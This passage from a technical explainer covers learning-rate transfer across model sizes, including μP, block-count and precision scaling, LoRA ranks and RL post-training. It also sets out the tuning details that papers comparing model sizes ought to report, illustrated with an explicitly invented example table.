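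A grid also covers only the settings someone thought to vary. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that in GRPO, the best number of answers to sample per question changes with the compute budget, which a grid of only learning rates and KL penalties would miss.

### Working out the large model's learning rate from a small one

Researchers could avoid much of this searching if they could calculate a large model's best learning rate from a small model's. Maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this possible to some extent in pretraining. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls their work a foundational breakthrough. μP applies to models of different widths, where width is the number of values each layer passes to the next.

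Each output of a layer of width n is a sum of n terms, and each term is a weight times an input. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. These small moves tend to push the output in the same direction, so they add up:

$$\text{change in output} \approx \eta \times n \times \text{typical input}$$

If the width grows fourfold and the learning rate η stays the same, each training step changes the layer's outputs four times as much. Dividing η by four cancels this. If the best rate for these layers is 1e-3 at a width of 1,000, μP sets it to 2.5e-4 at a width of 4,000. μP also rescales the random starting weights and the outputs of certain layers, so that training behaves similarly at every width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes the resulting procedure, μTransfer, in which developers find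 the best rate on a small model and calculate the large model's rate from it.

Developers change more than width as they scale up. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that μP transferred the learning rate across widths, but longer runs still needed lower rates. *Predictable Scale* (2025) states that μP gives no guidance when the amount or kind of data changes.

There is also some doubt about why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, keeps the updates comparable across widths. Two teams that both use μP but set weight decay differently may therefore not get equally good learning rates for their large models.

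### Does this carry over to post-training?

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) point out in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that a pretrained model has a fixed width, so there is no narrower copy to tune on. A smaller model from the same family is not a direct substitute, because it has had its own pretraining and may have a different number of layers.

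Language models consist of a stack of similar blocks, and another proposed shortcut is to search for the best learning rate while training only the last block. The rate for training k blocks is then this rate divided by k if the computer stores the weights in 32-bit precision, or by the square root of k if it stores them in 16-bit precision. For a model with 32 blocks, the rate falls by a factor of 32 in the first case and 5.7 in the second.

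The reasoning is that each block contributes about equally to the fall in loss, so training k blocks at rate η lowers the loss by an amount proportional to kη per step. To keep that amount constant as k grows, η must fall as 1/k. In 16-bit precision, rounding erases many small updates, and a lower rate erases more of them. The fall in loss is then proportional to kη², so η only has to fall as 1/√k.

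The rules held for supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models from 1B to 7B, and for reinforcement learning on an 8B model. For Llama-2-7B, the method cut the compute needed to try 16 learning rates to about an eighth, which would make it much more practical to tune the learning rate for each model size. The results also show that numerical precision can be a confound. A team that trains its small model in 32-bit precision and its large one in 16-bit to save memory has changed the best learning rate as well as the model size.

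For LoRA, theory and experiments don't quite agree. The same three authors' *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) extends the reasoning behind μP to LoRA's added matrices. With the usual starting values, the best rate should fall with the square root of the width, or by 29% for each doubling. Thinking Machines' *SL hyperparams* instead gives a formula fitted to experiments:

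$$\eta \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{width}}\right)^{P}$$

Doubling the width lowers the recommended learning rate by 5% for Qwen models (P = 0.0775) and by 42% for Llama models (P = 0.781). O'Neill and colleagues found no clear change in either family. Their Qwen models range from 1.7B to 32B, but the width only grows from 2,048 to 5,120, so the square-root rule predicts that the rate falls by a factor of 1.6. That would be hard to detect when the learning rates tested are about three times apart.

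There is less evidence on how learning rates should change with model size in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that the tenfold difference in learning rate between LoRA and full fine-tuning also held there, but it ran those experiments on 8B models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends 5e-7 to 1e-6 for one method at 14B and warns that 1e-5 makes small models collapse, but it doesn't give a rule for calculating one size's rate from another's. For now, a fair comparison across sizes in reinforcement learning needs a learning-rate search at each size.

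### What to report

Many papers describe their hyperparameter search too briefly for readers to judge it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* notes that publications do not normally include exact tuning protocols or even the ranges searched. A good description takes only a few lines. For example, *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) lists the five learning rates tried for each model, states that the choice between them was made on validation data, and gives the chosen value for each model.

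A study that compares model sizes should report:

- the learning rate, schedule, batch size, KL penalty, number of steps and numerical precision at each size
- the range and number of settings tried at each size, the score used to choose between them, and the results of those that lost
- the KL divergence from the starting model, and the task performance, at every saved checkpoint
- which checkpoint the main results come from, and how the researchers chose it
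- the number of seeds at each size, with the result for each one.

Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), adds that researchers should explain how they chose the range. Seeds deserve particular attention because researchers often train large models with only one. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which comparisons with one run per method reported a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real improvements.

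An invented report shows how much these details can change a reader's view:

| | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, % | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Learning rates tried | 7, from 1e-7 to 1e-4 | 7, from 1e-7 to 1e-4 | 3, from 5e-7 to 5e-6 |
| Learning rate chosen | 3e-6 | 1e-6 | 5e-7 |
| KL divergence at the end, nats | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Failures fall steadily with size in the first row, but the other rows show that the models differed in more than size. The 70B model had the smallest search, its chosen learning rate was the lowest one tried, and it moved a fifth as far from its starting point as the 1B model. Its 6% failure rate also comes from a single run. If the researchers saved checkpoints, they could measure how often the 1B model failed when it had moved only 6 nats, without training anything new.
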